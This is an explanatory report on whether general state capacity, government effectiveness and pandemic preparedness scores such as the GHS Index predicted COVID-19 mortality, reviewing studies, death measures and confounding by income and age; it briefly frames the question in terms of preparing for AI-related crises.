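# Does general state capacity predict how well countries handle novel technological crises?

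## What are state capacity and preparedness, and how are they measured?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes collecting taxes, administering programmes, enforcing laws and delivering services. Political scientists have long expected capable states to fare better in emergencies than weak ones. Health organisations have added a narrower measure, the preparedness index, which scores how ready a country is for a given kind of threat before a crisis occurs. The best-known example appeared a few months before COVID-19.

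In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. A year later the highest-rated countries were reporting the most COVID-19 deaths, and Gisselquist and Vaccaro (2021) set out to explain why in *COVID-19 and the state*. NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* had already argued that capacity is not enough if a government fails to use it. It also noted that the United States had scored zero on public confidence in government, the score given to countries where less than a quarter of the public has such confidence.

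The puzzle matters beyond epidemics because governments now have to prepare for crises that AI systems or their misuse might cause, and they have little experience of such crises. They can spend on general resilience, meaning abilities useful in many kinds of crisis, such as a competent civil service, emergency services, public trust and spare capacity. They can also spend on AI-specific preparedness, meaning plans, powers, staff and tools intended only for AI crises. The argument for general resilience depends on the assumption that well-run states cope better even with dangers they have never faced, which only past crises can test.

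### What state capacity is, and what it is not

Scholars use the term "state capacity" loosely. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman reduce its many meanings to three abilities that every modern state needs. Extractive capacity, which other writers call fiscal capacity, is the ability to raise revenue. Coercive capacity is the ability to defend borders, keep order and enforce the law. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, deliver services and regulate commerce, and it depends on trained officials, good records and a presence across the whole territory. The three depend on each other. To collect income tax, for example, a government needs records, honest agents and some means of enforcement.

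State capacity differs from wealth, because a government can get rich from minerals or customs duties, which take little administrative skill to collect. It also differs from democracy, which concerns how a country chooses its policies, not whether officials can carry them out. Singapore, for example, ranks among the 25 highest countries on Hanson and Sigman's measure despite its limited democracy. Hanson and Sigman also distinguish capacity from political will. They leave school enrolment and infant mortality out of their measure because a poor figure may mean that a government could not act or that it had other priorities. A government's late response to a pandemic is ambiguous in the same way.

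Trust is a belief citizens hold about each other or their government. Gisselquist and Vaccaro treat the related idea of legitimacy, the population's consent to the state's rule, as a separate dimension from capacity, and expect it to work mainly through voluntary compliance. Preparedness for a specific threat consists of things like laboratories, stockpiles and response plans, and a country that collects taxes very well may still have nobody trained to trace contacts.

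### Measures of capacity and trust

Researchers cannot observe state capacity directly, so most of them borrow the World Bank's score for government effectiveness. It summarises perceptions of public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of the government's decisions. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain how the Bank makes it. The raw material for this score and five related ones comes from 35 sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments. The Bank first puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 0.33, and averages the answers within each source. It then assumes that each source gives a noisy reading of the same hidden quantity:

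y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the source's rating of a country, g is the country's true level of governance, ε is the source's error, and α and β convert that source's scale into the common one. A source with a smaller error variance, σ², gets more weight. Its weight is 1/σ² divided by one plus the sum of 1/σ² over all the sources. In practice, this gives more weight to sources that agree with the rest, which may not be more accurate, because experts who read the same reports may share the same mistakes.

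The result is a score between roughly −2.5 and 2.5, which the Bank has also published on a scale from 0 to 100 since December 2025. Each score has a margin of error, and for 2024 only a little over 60 per cent of country pairs differ by more than chance on the Bank's six governance scores, so a gap of a few places in the ranking means little. Perceptions also shift with ideology and recent events. A score from 2021 may partly reflect what people thought of their government's handling of the pandemic, so only scores from before 2020 can be used to predict that handling. The World Bank (2025) cautions that the scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms.

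Hanson and Sigman rely less on opinion. They combine 21 indicators, including tax revenue as a share of GDP, how often a country holds a census, military spending and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. They also include the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes, which are hard to collect, and the share from trade taxes, which are easy to collect. Their statistical model treats each indicator as a constant, plus a multiple of the country's hidden capacity (a latent variable), plus error, and estimates the capacity scores that best fit all the indicators together. When Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate two or three separate dimensions, the model did not converge. A study that uses their single score therefore cannot show whether tax collectors, police or administrators accounted for its results.

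They compare their score with others using the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relationship, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line. Their score has a correlation of 0.91 with World Bank government effectiveness, but the two measures share some underlying sources, so this is weaker confirmation than it appears. A more independent check used a study in which economists sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries. Among countries of equal income, a one-point higher capacity score was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned. The score is weakest on coercion, since it is almost uncorrelated with the number of police officers (r = 0.03) and only weakly correlated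 with the number of soldiers (r = 0.26), and it stops in 2015.

Surveys measure trust by asking people whether most others can be trusted, or whether they have confidence in their government. A country can score well on one question and badly on the other. The World Values Survey covers more than 100 economies, but Jiang and colleagues note that its rounds in any one country are typically about eight years apart, so a "pre-pandemic" figure may predate the pandemic by several years. The Gallup World Poll also asks about confidence in national institutions. Respondents may hold back on sensitive subjects, so where criticism is dangerous, high reported trust in government may partly reflect caution.

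### Measures of preparedness

Researchers compile the GHS Index only from public documents and data. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) describes 171 questions, most of them yes-or-no, in six equally weighted categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. One question covers how countries vet people who work with dangerous pathogens. A country gets 3 points if it requires drug tests, background checks and psychological tests, and 1 point if it requires only one of these.

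This method yields a score that anyone can check, but it favours what a government has put on paper. It misses secret plans and measures of speed, such as the average time between spotting an emergency and starting to respond. Economist Impact invited all 195 governments to check its answers, and 19 replied. It asks readers to treat the index "not as a predictive measure" but as an assessment of existing capacities, because political decisions, the type of disease and chance all affect what happens in an outbreak.

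Two features of the index complicate any test of it. First, its risk category, which makes up a sixth of the total, includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government, so the index partly measures general state capacity. Second, research for the 2021 edition ran from August 2020 to June 2021, and that edition added an indicator on contact tracing and changed the weights in response to COVID-19. Only the scores published in 2019 predate the pandemic. The 2021 edition is still the latest global one; Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) presents a newer index for Africa only.

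The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a different kind of review, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). Under WHO's *Joint External Evaluation Tool* (2022), a government that volunteers first assesses itself. International experts then visit, and the two sides agree on scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) in 19 areas, from laboratories to radiation emergencies. The visitors can learn things that aren't in public documents, but the government has a say in its own scores. None of the 19 areas covers the government as a whole or the public's trust in it.

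Limited coverage is a larger problem. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) found that 55 of 196 states had public results at the time. Of those 55, 38 were low-income or lower-middle-income countries, and only one was in the Americas.

### The tie with income

The measures of capacity and preparedness all rise with national income. Hanson and Sigman report a correlation of 0.79 between their score and the logarithm of GDP per person. Squaring that figure shows that income could statistically account for about 62 per cent of the variation in measured capacity. Gupta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between JEE scores and GDP per person. Among the 23 African countries in their sample, it was only 0.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the overall link therefore reflects the gap between poor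 and rich regions.

Richer countries also tend to score higher on the GHS Index. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), the 60 high-income countries averaged 51.9, compared with 40.2 for all countries. Trust in government tracks wealth less closely. The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, cites a finding that only four in ten people in OECD countries, most of which are rich, trust their national government.

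Income can be a confounder, a third factor that influences both state capacity and crisis outcomes and so creates or hides a link between them. Rich countries have more capable governments and better hospitals. They also have older populations, and COVID-19 kills mainly the old, so countries with capable governments can have higher death rates because of age. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing countries of similar income or age structure, but correcting for income can remove too much. Hanson and Sigman found that states with higher capacity in 1960 were richer in 2010 than others that had started with the same income. If good government makes countries rich, holding income constant removes part of the benefit that researchers want to measure.

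### Why COVID-19 is the main evidence

A novel technological crisis is a sudden, large harm from a technology whose failures the responsible authorities have little or no experience with. Such crises are rare, and most affect only one country or a few, which makes it hard to separate the quality of the response from the severity of the crisis. COVID-19 was a biological event, but it is useful for comparing governments because the virus was new, spread in weeks, and confronted nearly every state with the same problem at almost the same time.

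The COVID-19 pandemic is an imperfect substitute for a novel technological crisis. Epidemics are an old kind of danger, and in 2020 most countries already had health ministries, laboratories and laws for dealing with them. Few have anything comparable for a failure of AI systems, so evidence from the pandemic may overstate how well governments would handle one. On the other hand, a government might be able to order a company to switch off a failing AI system, an option it did not have with the virus.

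Comparing countries also requires comparable death counts. Official COVID-19 deaths depend on testing, and *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that countries with weak surveillance commonly undercounted by factors of 50 to 100. Most careful studies therefore use excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. According to the Economics Observatory, Peru and Mongolia have similar incomes, but in 2020–22 Peru had 45 per cent more deaths than expected and Mongolia 1.4 per cent more. Excess mortality doesn't depend on COVID-19 diagnoses, and it includes people who died because hospitals were full. Where death registers are incomplete, though, it has to be estimated with a model.

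Excess mortality alone does not correct for age, so Ledesma and colleagues calculate an age-standardised mortality ratio. They multiply the COVID-19 death rate of each age group in a reference country, the United States, by the number of people of that age in the country under study. Adding up the age groups gives the deaths that country would have had at American rates. They then divide the country's excess deaths by that sum. A country with 15,000 excess deaths where American rates imply 10,000 has a ratio of 1.5.

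### Correlation, prediction and cause

Suppose that towns with more smoke alarms have had fewer deaths from fire. That is a correlation. Alarms also predict deaths if an insurer can use this year's alarm counts to forecast next year's deaths better than it could without them. Neither finding shows that handing out alarms would save anyone. Perhaps alarms are common in towns with new houses, and the safe wiring in those houses prevents the deaths. The insurer can still use the counts to set its prices, but a mayor who buys alarms for old houses may be wasting money.

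Claims about state capacity divide in the same way. One claim is that state capacity correlates with good outcomes in a crisis. A second is that it predicts those outcomes in advance, which requires testing a model out of sample, on cases not used to fit it. A third is that raising state capacity improves outcomes, and a finance ministry needs evidence for this claim before it spends money on general resilience.

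The causal claim is also the hardest to test, because capacity changes slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared the World Bank's governance scores for 2004 and 2024 and found a statistically significant improvement in only about 7 per cent of economies and a significant decline in about 6 per cent. Researchers therefore have few chances to study a government that became clearly more capable and then faced a crisis. Most compare different countries instead, which introduces confounders.

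## Did pandemic preparedness scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

Preparedness indices predicted outcomes poorly in the first studies that tested them against the pandemic. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) expected countries with higher scores to detect their first COVID-19 case sooner and have fewer deaths. They used the GHS Index and an average of the JEE's 19 areas, which was available for 96 countries. The two measures were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). But by 1 July 2020, countries that scored higher on either measure tended to have reported more deaths per million people (r = 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE).

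A country's age structure predicted its COVID-19 death rate better than either index did. When Haider and colleagues put several national characteristics into one statistical model, each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher, and neither index made a detectable difference. The countries with high scores also had older populations, so their higher death rates are not evidence that preparation did harm.

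The indices were no better at predicting how quickly countries detected their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. Haider and colleagues used flight data to estimate how many infected travellers each was likely to have received from China. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, that estimate explained about 63 per cent of the variation in how soon the first case was detected, and adding the GHS Index explained almost no more. This is a weak test of surveillance, though, because it excludes countries that missed their first infections until March, and good surveillance should prevent such failures.

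Other teams reached similar results. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reported that the index had failed most published tests, and that several had found more deaths in countries with higher scores. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and outcomes.

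### Uncounted deaths and older populations

Most of the early studies relied on reported deaths, which depend on a country's ability to test patients and certify causes of death. A country that does this well reports a higher death rate than one that does it badly, even if the same share of people died in both. This biases the results against the index, because many of the abilities that raise a country's score also raise its reported death toll.

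*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, after adjusting for income, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with a 10.6 per cent rise in the share of COVID-19 deaths that a country recorded. The links between preparedness and complete data were two to four times stronger in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Some undercounts were very large. Ledesma and colleagues cite a study in Zambia that tested the bodies of people who had died and found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figure.

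Age distorts the comparison in the same direction. Suppose two countries each have one million people, with 20 per cent over 65 in the first and 4 per cent in the second. Suppose also that in a reference country COVID-19 killed 0.5 of every 1,000 people under 65 and 10 of every 1,000 people over 65. The table shows the deaths expected at those rates and the resulting ratios.

| | Older country | Younger country |
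|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected deaths over 65 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 400 | 480 |
| Expected deaths in total | 2,400 | 880 |
| Actual excess deaths | 1,800 | 1,320 |
| Excess deaths per 1,000 people | 1.8 | 1.32 |
| Age-standardised mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The country with the older population had a higher crude death rate, but it had 25% fewer deaths than its age structure implied, while the younger country had 50% more. Crude death rates can therefore make preparation look useless or even harmful when it is neither.

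A study's result could also depend on when its data ended. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between the GHS Index and reported deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The sample is small and European, and national income predicted excess mortality there about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69 respectively.

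### The index after correction

Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove both distortions at once. They took estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, and converted them into age-standardised mortality ratios. Before the age correction, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Both calculations use the same estimates of excess deaths, so the age correction alone accounts for the change.

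A correlation of −0.39 is moderate and means that the index could statistically account for about 15 per cent (0.39 squared) of the differences between countries. When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for GDP per person, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, for example 1.29 instead of 1.5. The result was nearly identical with the pre-pandemic 2019 edition of the index, and it held when they accounted for how strict each government's restrictions were.

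Government effectiveness, one item in the index's risk category, had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, stronger than that of the index as a whole. Emergency planning had a correlation of −0.27. Exercising response plans (−0.12) and emergency response operation (−0.03) sound closer to what a government does in a crisis, but they had almost no correlation with the ratio. The correlation for the size of the epidemiology workforce was −0.11.

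The weak correlation shows that the index's exercise score was little help in predicting which countries would do well. This does not mean exercises are useless, because the index relies on public documents and its score may not distinguish a country that rehearsed seriously from one that published a report about a token drill.

Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three of these would look significant by luck alone, so they lowered the threshold to 0.09 per cent. The overall index narrowly misses that threshold once income is in the model, according to their published p-values (a p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least as strong if there were really none). Of the individual items that meet it, all but one belong to the risk category, and the exception concerns agreements with other countries on emergency response. The overall index is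 still significant by their confidence intervals, which should include the same correction but are more lenient. On both sets of figures, the evidence is stronger for the items about government and society than for the items about epidemics.

The United States remained an outlier. Among the 57 high-income countries in the study, it had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio, and it ranked 30th on the risk category. Critics often cite the American case. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists Vietnam, Mauritius, Uruguay, Ethiopia and Norway as countries that ranked lower and fared better. But every other country ranked below the United States, so such a list shows that the top country did badly but not whether the ranking predicted deaths in the other 182.

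### How far to trust the corrected result

Three of the eight authors worked at NTI, which publishes the index with partners, though the study also reports results that count against the index. The larger problem is that the main result depends on which death estimates are used. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those from WHO or *The Economist*, the link between the overall index and mortality disappeared. The effect of five extra points went from −0.21 to 0.07 with the WHO estimates and 0.01 with *The Economist*'s, and neither differs reliably from zero. Only the risk category remained linked to lower mortality under all three sets of estimates.

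The three sets of estimates differ most where governments keep poor records. Among countries that scored below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's, which makes high scores look more protective. Ledesma and colleagues defend IHME's figures by arguing that the other two sets follow reported COVID-19 deaths more closely, and that reported deaths are least reliable in these countries. The Zambian study supports this argument by giving a reason to expect WHO's figures to be too low in such places, but it doesn't show that IHME's are right.

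IHME had to estimate excess deaths with a statistical model for almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, because direct counts were missing. Ledesma and colleagues say that the model used "various predictive covariates", meaning national characteristics that help to estimate the missing deaths, but they do not list them. If the quality of health care was among them, the model would have assigned more deaths to countries with weak health systems, which also score low on the GHS Index. The correlation would then be partly circular, because the modellers would have built part of it into the death estimates.

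The age correction may also make the index look more predictive than it is. Ledesma and colleagues used American death rates as their reference. Rates from 21 other countries gave almost the same ratios, but all 22 countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Some evidence suggests that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries, where more of the deaths are among younger people. If so, American rates underestimate the expected deaths in a young, poor country, which makes its ratio too high. But younger people may die more often in poor countries because hospitals there are worse, in which case the high ratio reflects a real lack of capacity.

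NTI presented the findings with more confidence than the study supports. In a press release titled *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*, it said that "pre-pandemic investments in capacity saved lives". The study found a correlation by comparing countries with higher and lower scores, but it did not test whether countries that had invested did better than they would have otherwise, so it does not show that the investments reduced deaths.

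### Rich and emerging economies

Income is another reason for doubt. In *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024) objected that tests of such measures must properly account for national income, and Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) published a reply. Adding GDP per person to a regression may not remove all of income's influence. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a study of selected countries, age-adjusted excess mortality falls as the logarithm of GDP per person rises, but the decline seems to flatten among richer countries. A straight-line adjustment fits such a curve badly, and the remaining influence of income can look like an effect of preparedness.

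Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, handled both problems differently. They included only the 59 countries with a GHS score and unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not have to rely on modelled deaths. They extended each country's 2015–19 trend to estimate how many deaths to expect without a pandemic, then expressed excess deaths as a share of expected deaths. This measure already allows for some of the difference in age between countries, because older populations have more expected deaths.

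Across all 59 countries, higher GHS scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association faded from 2022. Jang and colleagues also analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. The association was weaker within each group and was not statistically significant in most years.

This could happen if, for example, every advanced economy scored about 58 and lost few people, while every emerging economy scored about 47 and lost many. Higher scores would go with fewer deaths across all the countries, but the score would not predict deaths within either group. The actual averages were 57.9 for advanced economies and 47.4 for emerging ones, though scores varied within both groups. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general structural capacity than as a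 predictor of deaths among similar countries.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Splitting 59 countries in two leaves fewer countries and a narrower range of scores in each group, so the analysis could easily miss a real but modest effect. Like any correction for income, comparing countries only within groups can also hide part of the benefit of good government. The sample leans towards richer countries, because they are the ones that count deaths every month, so it leaves out many of the countries where weak capacity might have mattered most.

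Jang and colleagues also entered all six categories of the index into one regression for 2021, along with each country's level of development. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to lower mortality. The model's average prediction was excess mortality of 18.7 per cent. The category scores lowered this to 11.6 per cent for advanced economies and raised it to 28.3 per cent for emerging ones, and the risk environment contributed most in both groups. The ranking of the categories is uncertain because the regression had many overlapping predictors and few countries, but it agrees with what Ledesma and colleagues found using different death data and many more countries.

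Undercounting also complicates a result from Jang and colleagues, who subtracted officially reported COVID-19 deaths from total excess deaths. Almost nothing remained in advanced economies, but the remainder in the median emerging economy was about 10 per cent of normal mortality in both 2020 and 2021. They attribute this remainder mainly to disrupted health care. Some of those people may have died of undiagnosed COVID-19, however, and death totals alone cannot separate the two explanations.

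### Islands

Geography can also hide a link between preparedness scores and deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index*, a briefing on research they published in December 2025, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories. They compared 2019 GHS scores with age-standardised excess mortality for 2020–21, adjusting for GDP per person and corruption. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere. Higher scores were associated with lower mortality in the other countries and territories, but there was no meaningful relation among the islands.

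Boyd and colleagues analysed the cube root of mortality to stop a few very high figures from dominating the results. The predicted reduction in deaths therefore depends on the mortality a country would otherwise have. Ten more points on the index are associated with 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 for a country that would otherwise have 100, and about 42 fewer for a country at the non-island average of 193. The full model accounts for 48 per cent of the variation in mortality outside the islands, but it also includes income and corruption, so the index accounts for only part of that figure.

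Many islands could close their borders and keep the virus out, and some did so despite weak laboratories and hospitals. If the virus never spreads, the quality of intensive care matters much less. The GHS Index took little account of border closures, and even gave higher marks to countries that had not recently restricted trade or travel because of an infectious disease. Small islands with low scores and few deaths weaken the correlation between higher scores and fewer deaths in any study that includes them with other countries, which helps to explain why results have varied so much.

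Separating islands from other countries makes the analysis a weaker test of prediction, because Boyd and colleagues did so after the pandemic had shown how well islands could do. Someone who had only the 2019 index at the start of 2020 would have had no instruction to interpret New Zealand's score differently from Belgium's. Boyd and colleagues also took their death figures from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so their result does not independently confirm what Ledesma and colleagues found.

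An early draft of the study reported that, among non-island countries, higher scores also went with better economic growth during the pandemic. In the published version, Boyd and colleagues found no robust evidence for this and concluded that factors other than health security drove economic results.

None of these studies made a true out-of-sample prediction. The 2019 scores predate the deaths, but the researchers fitted their models to the same countries whose deaths they were explaining, and they chose their adjustments after those deaths had occurred.

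### What the indices are for

In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review of the handling of COVID-19, called the indices' failure to predict outcomes a reason for fundamental reassessment. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) disagree in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* They argue that the JEE and the GHS Index exist to show governments and donors which gaps to fix, such as a missing laboratory network, and were never meant to predict outcomes. They add that such capacities are necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders must also use them and the public must cooperate.

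Stoto and colleagues also doubt that comparisons between countries can settle the matter. A country's death total doesn't show who died or how much schooling or income people lost because of the response. It also combines phases of the pandemic that required different abilities, from tracing contacts in early 2020 to distributing vaccines in 2021. These objections are fair, but they apply equally to comparisons of death totals that seem to support an index.

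Stoto and colleagues nevertheless welcome the findings of Ledesma and colleagues as evidence that the GHS Index captures social strengths as well as preparedness. But they misread the findings when they write that the risk category had the strongest link with mortality after controlling for the other five categories. Ledesma and colleagues ran a separate regression for each measure, so their work cannot show what the risk category adds when the others stay the same. The single regression that Jang and colleagues ran comes closer to doing so.

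Countries did not always need these capacities to keep mortality low. Some islands with low scores also had low mortality, since closing the border could substitute for much of what the index measures. A more defensible claim is that the capacities are necessary once a virus is spreading widely. The evidence from outside the islands is consistent with that, though it depends on the disputed death estimates.

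The defence also limits how a government can use the scores. An index that finds gaps can help a health ministry decide what to repair, but a finance ministry can't use it to estimate how many lives the repair would save, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere in the civil service. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the items in the index are connected with outcomes, and an item such as emergency response operation, with a correlation near zero, needs more justification than being on a checklist.

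In a companion post, *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?*, Stoto and colleagues recommend better ways to measure preparedness, namely simulation exercises, reviews during and after real emergencies, and a target known as 7-1-7. The target allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to inform the national authorities and seven more to begin an effective response. Health officials can apply it to ordinary outbreaks of measles or cholera to learn where their system is slow without waiting for a pandemic. It also measures speed, which the GHS Index largely misses.

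## Did effective government predict COVID-19 deaths?

Government effectiveness, one item in the GHS Index, was more closely linked to age-standardised mortality than the index as a whole. Ordinary administrative ability may therefore have mattered more than preparation for epidemics. The results of several studies that test this directly depend heavily on which deaths they count and when.

The ways an effective government could save lives changed during the pandemic. In early 2020, when cases were few, officials had to test people, return the results quickly and trace contacts. Once the virus was spreading widely, they had to get people to obey limits on gatherings and stay-at-home orders. Income support mattered too, because people in informal work who cannot afford to store food may have to break a lockdown to eat (Bosancianu, Humphreys and colleagues, 2020, *Political and Social Correlates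 of Covid-19 Mortality*). From December 2020, the main new task was delivering vaccines.

Gisselquist and Vaccaro found that more capable states carried out far more tests per person (r = 0.79) and offered more generous economic support (r = 0.56), though the link with economic support was not statistically significant after they adjusted for income and other factors. Capable governments did not adopt stricter rules than others, and they tended to act later. More capable states took longer to close schools after their fifth confirmed case (r = 0.58). Singapore waited more than two months, while Papua New Guinea closed its schools more than three weeks before its fifth case. The virus reached many capable states early, so governments elsewhere had more warning and could copy their responses.

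Bosancianu and colleagues also give reasons why capacity might not help. The ability to carry out a policy helps less when nobody knows which policy is best, as was often true in early 2020. Persuading people to stay at home takes less administrative skill than collecting taxes. A weak state may even be somewhat protected at first if war has destroyed roads that would have helped a virus spread.

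### Reported deaths and case fatality

In June 2020 Bosancianu and colleagues compared reported deaths per person with government effectiveness and 17 other political and social measures. They chose most of their controls with an algorithm that picks the variables that best predict deaths in countries left out of the calculation. It selected the share of people over 65, life expectancy, the prevalence of respiratory disease and health spending per person. The researchers added a score for how well each country detects and reports epidemics.

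Before these adjustments, countries with more effective governments had reported more deaths, but the adjustments reversed the relationship. Across 143 countries, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in government effectiveness was associated with a decrease of 0.25 in the paper's logarithmic measure of deaths on 1 April. The evidence was weak (p = 0.10). The paper prints identical figures for 31 May, evidently by mistake, so the size of the link on that date is unknown.

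*State capacity in responding to COVID-19* (Serikbayeva, Abdulla and Oskenbayev, 2020) studied the case fatality rate, or deaths divided by confirmed cases. It grouped countries by whether their rate on 21 May 2020 was below 2 per cent, between 2 and 6 per cent, or above 6 per cent. The full model covered 137 countries and adjusted for democracy, testing policy, stay-at-home orders, the share of elderly people, doctors and hospital beds. One extra point of government effectiveness, about one standard deviation, was associated with 54 per cent lower odds of being in the highest category.

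The raw correlation between government effectiveness and case fatality was only 0.08. The link became much stronger when Serikbayeva and colleagues controlled for the share of elderly people in each country. Differences in that share had also distorted early tests of the GHS Index.

Case fatality also depends on how many infections a country finds. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 infections and 100 deaths. If one confirms 4,000 of its infections and the other confirms 1,000, their case fatality rates are 2.5 and 10 per cent, although the virus was equally deadly in both. Capable states test more, so they would tend to have lower case fatality even if they prevented no deaths. Serikbayeva and colleagues adjusted for how early and how widely governments offered tests, but not for the number of tests carried out.

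Gisselquist and Vaccaro studied COVID-19 deaths reported by 15 November 2020, just before mass vaccination. They measured state capacity with a German Development Institute index that scores states from 0 to 1 on their ability to carry out policies. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per person (r = 0.53). But the relationship turned negative in a model of 96 countries that adjusted for income, population density, the share of people over 65 and tests per person, and in a second model that also adjusted for world region. It was negative again when they replaced the index with a measure of public services. In these models, a score 0.1 higher on either scale went with 35 to 42 per cent fewer reported deaths.

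That is a large difference, but it depends on what the controls remove. Age made no statistically detectable difference to deaths in these models. Richer countries reported more deaths, and so did countries that tested more, until the model included region. Part of the reversal may therefore come from removing differences in how well countries counted their dead. Adjusting for tests may also hide some of the benefit of capacity, since testing is one of the ways capacity should save lives.

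Region mattered even more than these controls. When Gisselquist and Vaccaro included it, their model accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in deaths, up from 35 per cent. Countries in East Asia and the Pacific reported about 96 per cent fewer deaths than otherwise similar countries in Europe and Central Asia, as did countries in sub-Saharan Africa. State capacity cannot explain these gaps, because the model holds it constant.

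### Excess deaths and later dates

The correlation between quality of government and COVID-19 deaths can be positive or negative depending on the outcome used, even before any adjustment for income or region. The table shows simple correlations with measures of government. A negative number means that better government went with fewer deaths.

| Outcome | Date | Measure of government | Correlation | Source |
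|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per person | November 2020 | State capacity | 0.53 | Gisselquist and Vaccaro |
| Deaths per confirmed case | May 2020 | Government effectiveness | 0.08 | Serikbayeva and colleagues |
| Deaths per confirmed case | November 2020 | State capacity | −0.17 | Gisselquist and Vaccaro |
| Age-standardised excess deaths | 2020–21 | Government effectiveness | −0.60 | Ledesma and colleagues |

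The samples differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of changing the outcome measure. But undercounting would produce much of this pattern. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, divided each country's reported deaths by its estimated excess deaths to measure how fully it had counted COVID-19 deaths. This ratio had a correlation of 0.69 with state capacity. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, found that democracies had far higher official death tolls than autocracies, mainly because autocracies under-reported.

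Some recent research still relies on official death tolls. *Governance in Crisis* (2025) relates measures of governance to reported deaths, which were 1.4 per 100,000 people in Nigeria, 218 in Germany and 364 in the United States. It acknowledges that under-reporting may explain some of these gaps.

The date on which deaths are counted matters because the virus spread first through rich, well-connected countries. *Politics, policy, and pandemic control* (Stowell, Immormino and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the logarithm of income per person and the number of weeks since a country's tenth death, so richer countries had had more time to accumulate deaths by any given day in 2020. Bosancianu and colleagues found no significant link between corruption and deaths on 1 April 2020, but found one on 31 May.

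da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2023), in *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries*, avoided both problems by using *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to December 2022. Because the World Bank's governance scores overlap so much, they merged government effectiveness with control of corruption, regulatory quality and the rule of law. Countries that scored better on this combination had fewer excess deaths in all three of the periods examined. In 2020, a score one standard deviation higher went with excess mortality 0.76 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for old age, body weight and altitude. That model covered 143 countries, and the models for the later periods covered slightly fewer.

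The estimate has several weaknesses. da Silva and colleagues considered income as a control, but a stepwise procedure dropped it before they added the governance scores, so some of the apparent effect of good government may be due to wealth. *The Economist* also estimated deaths with a machine-learning model where records were missing. Finally, the coefficients for the periods ending in 2020 and 2021 are almost the same, which is hard to explain because deaths are supposed to accumulate from one period to the next.

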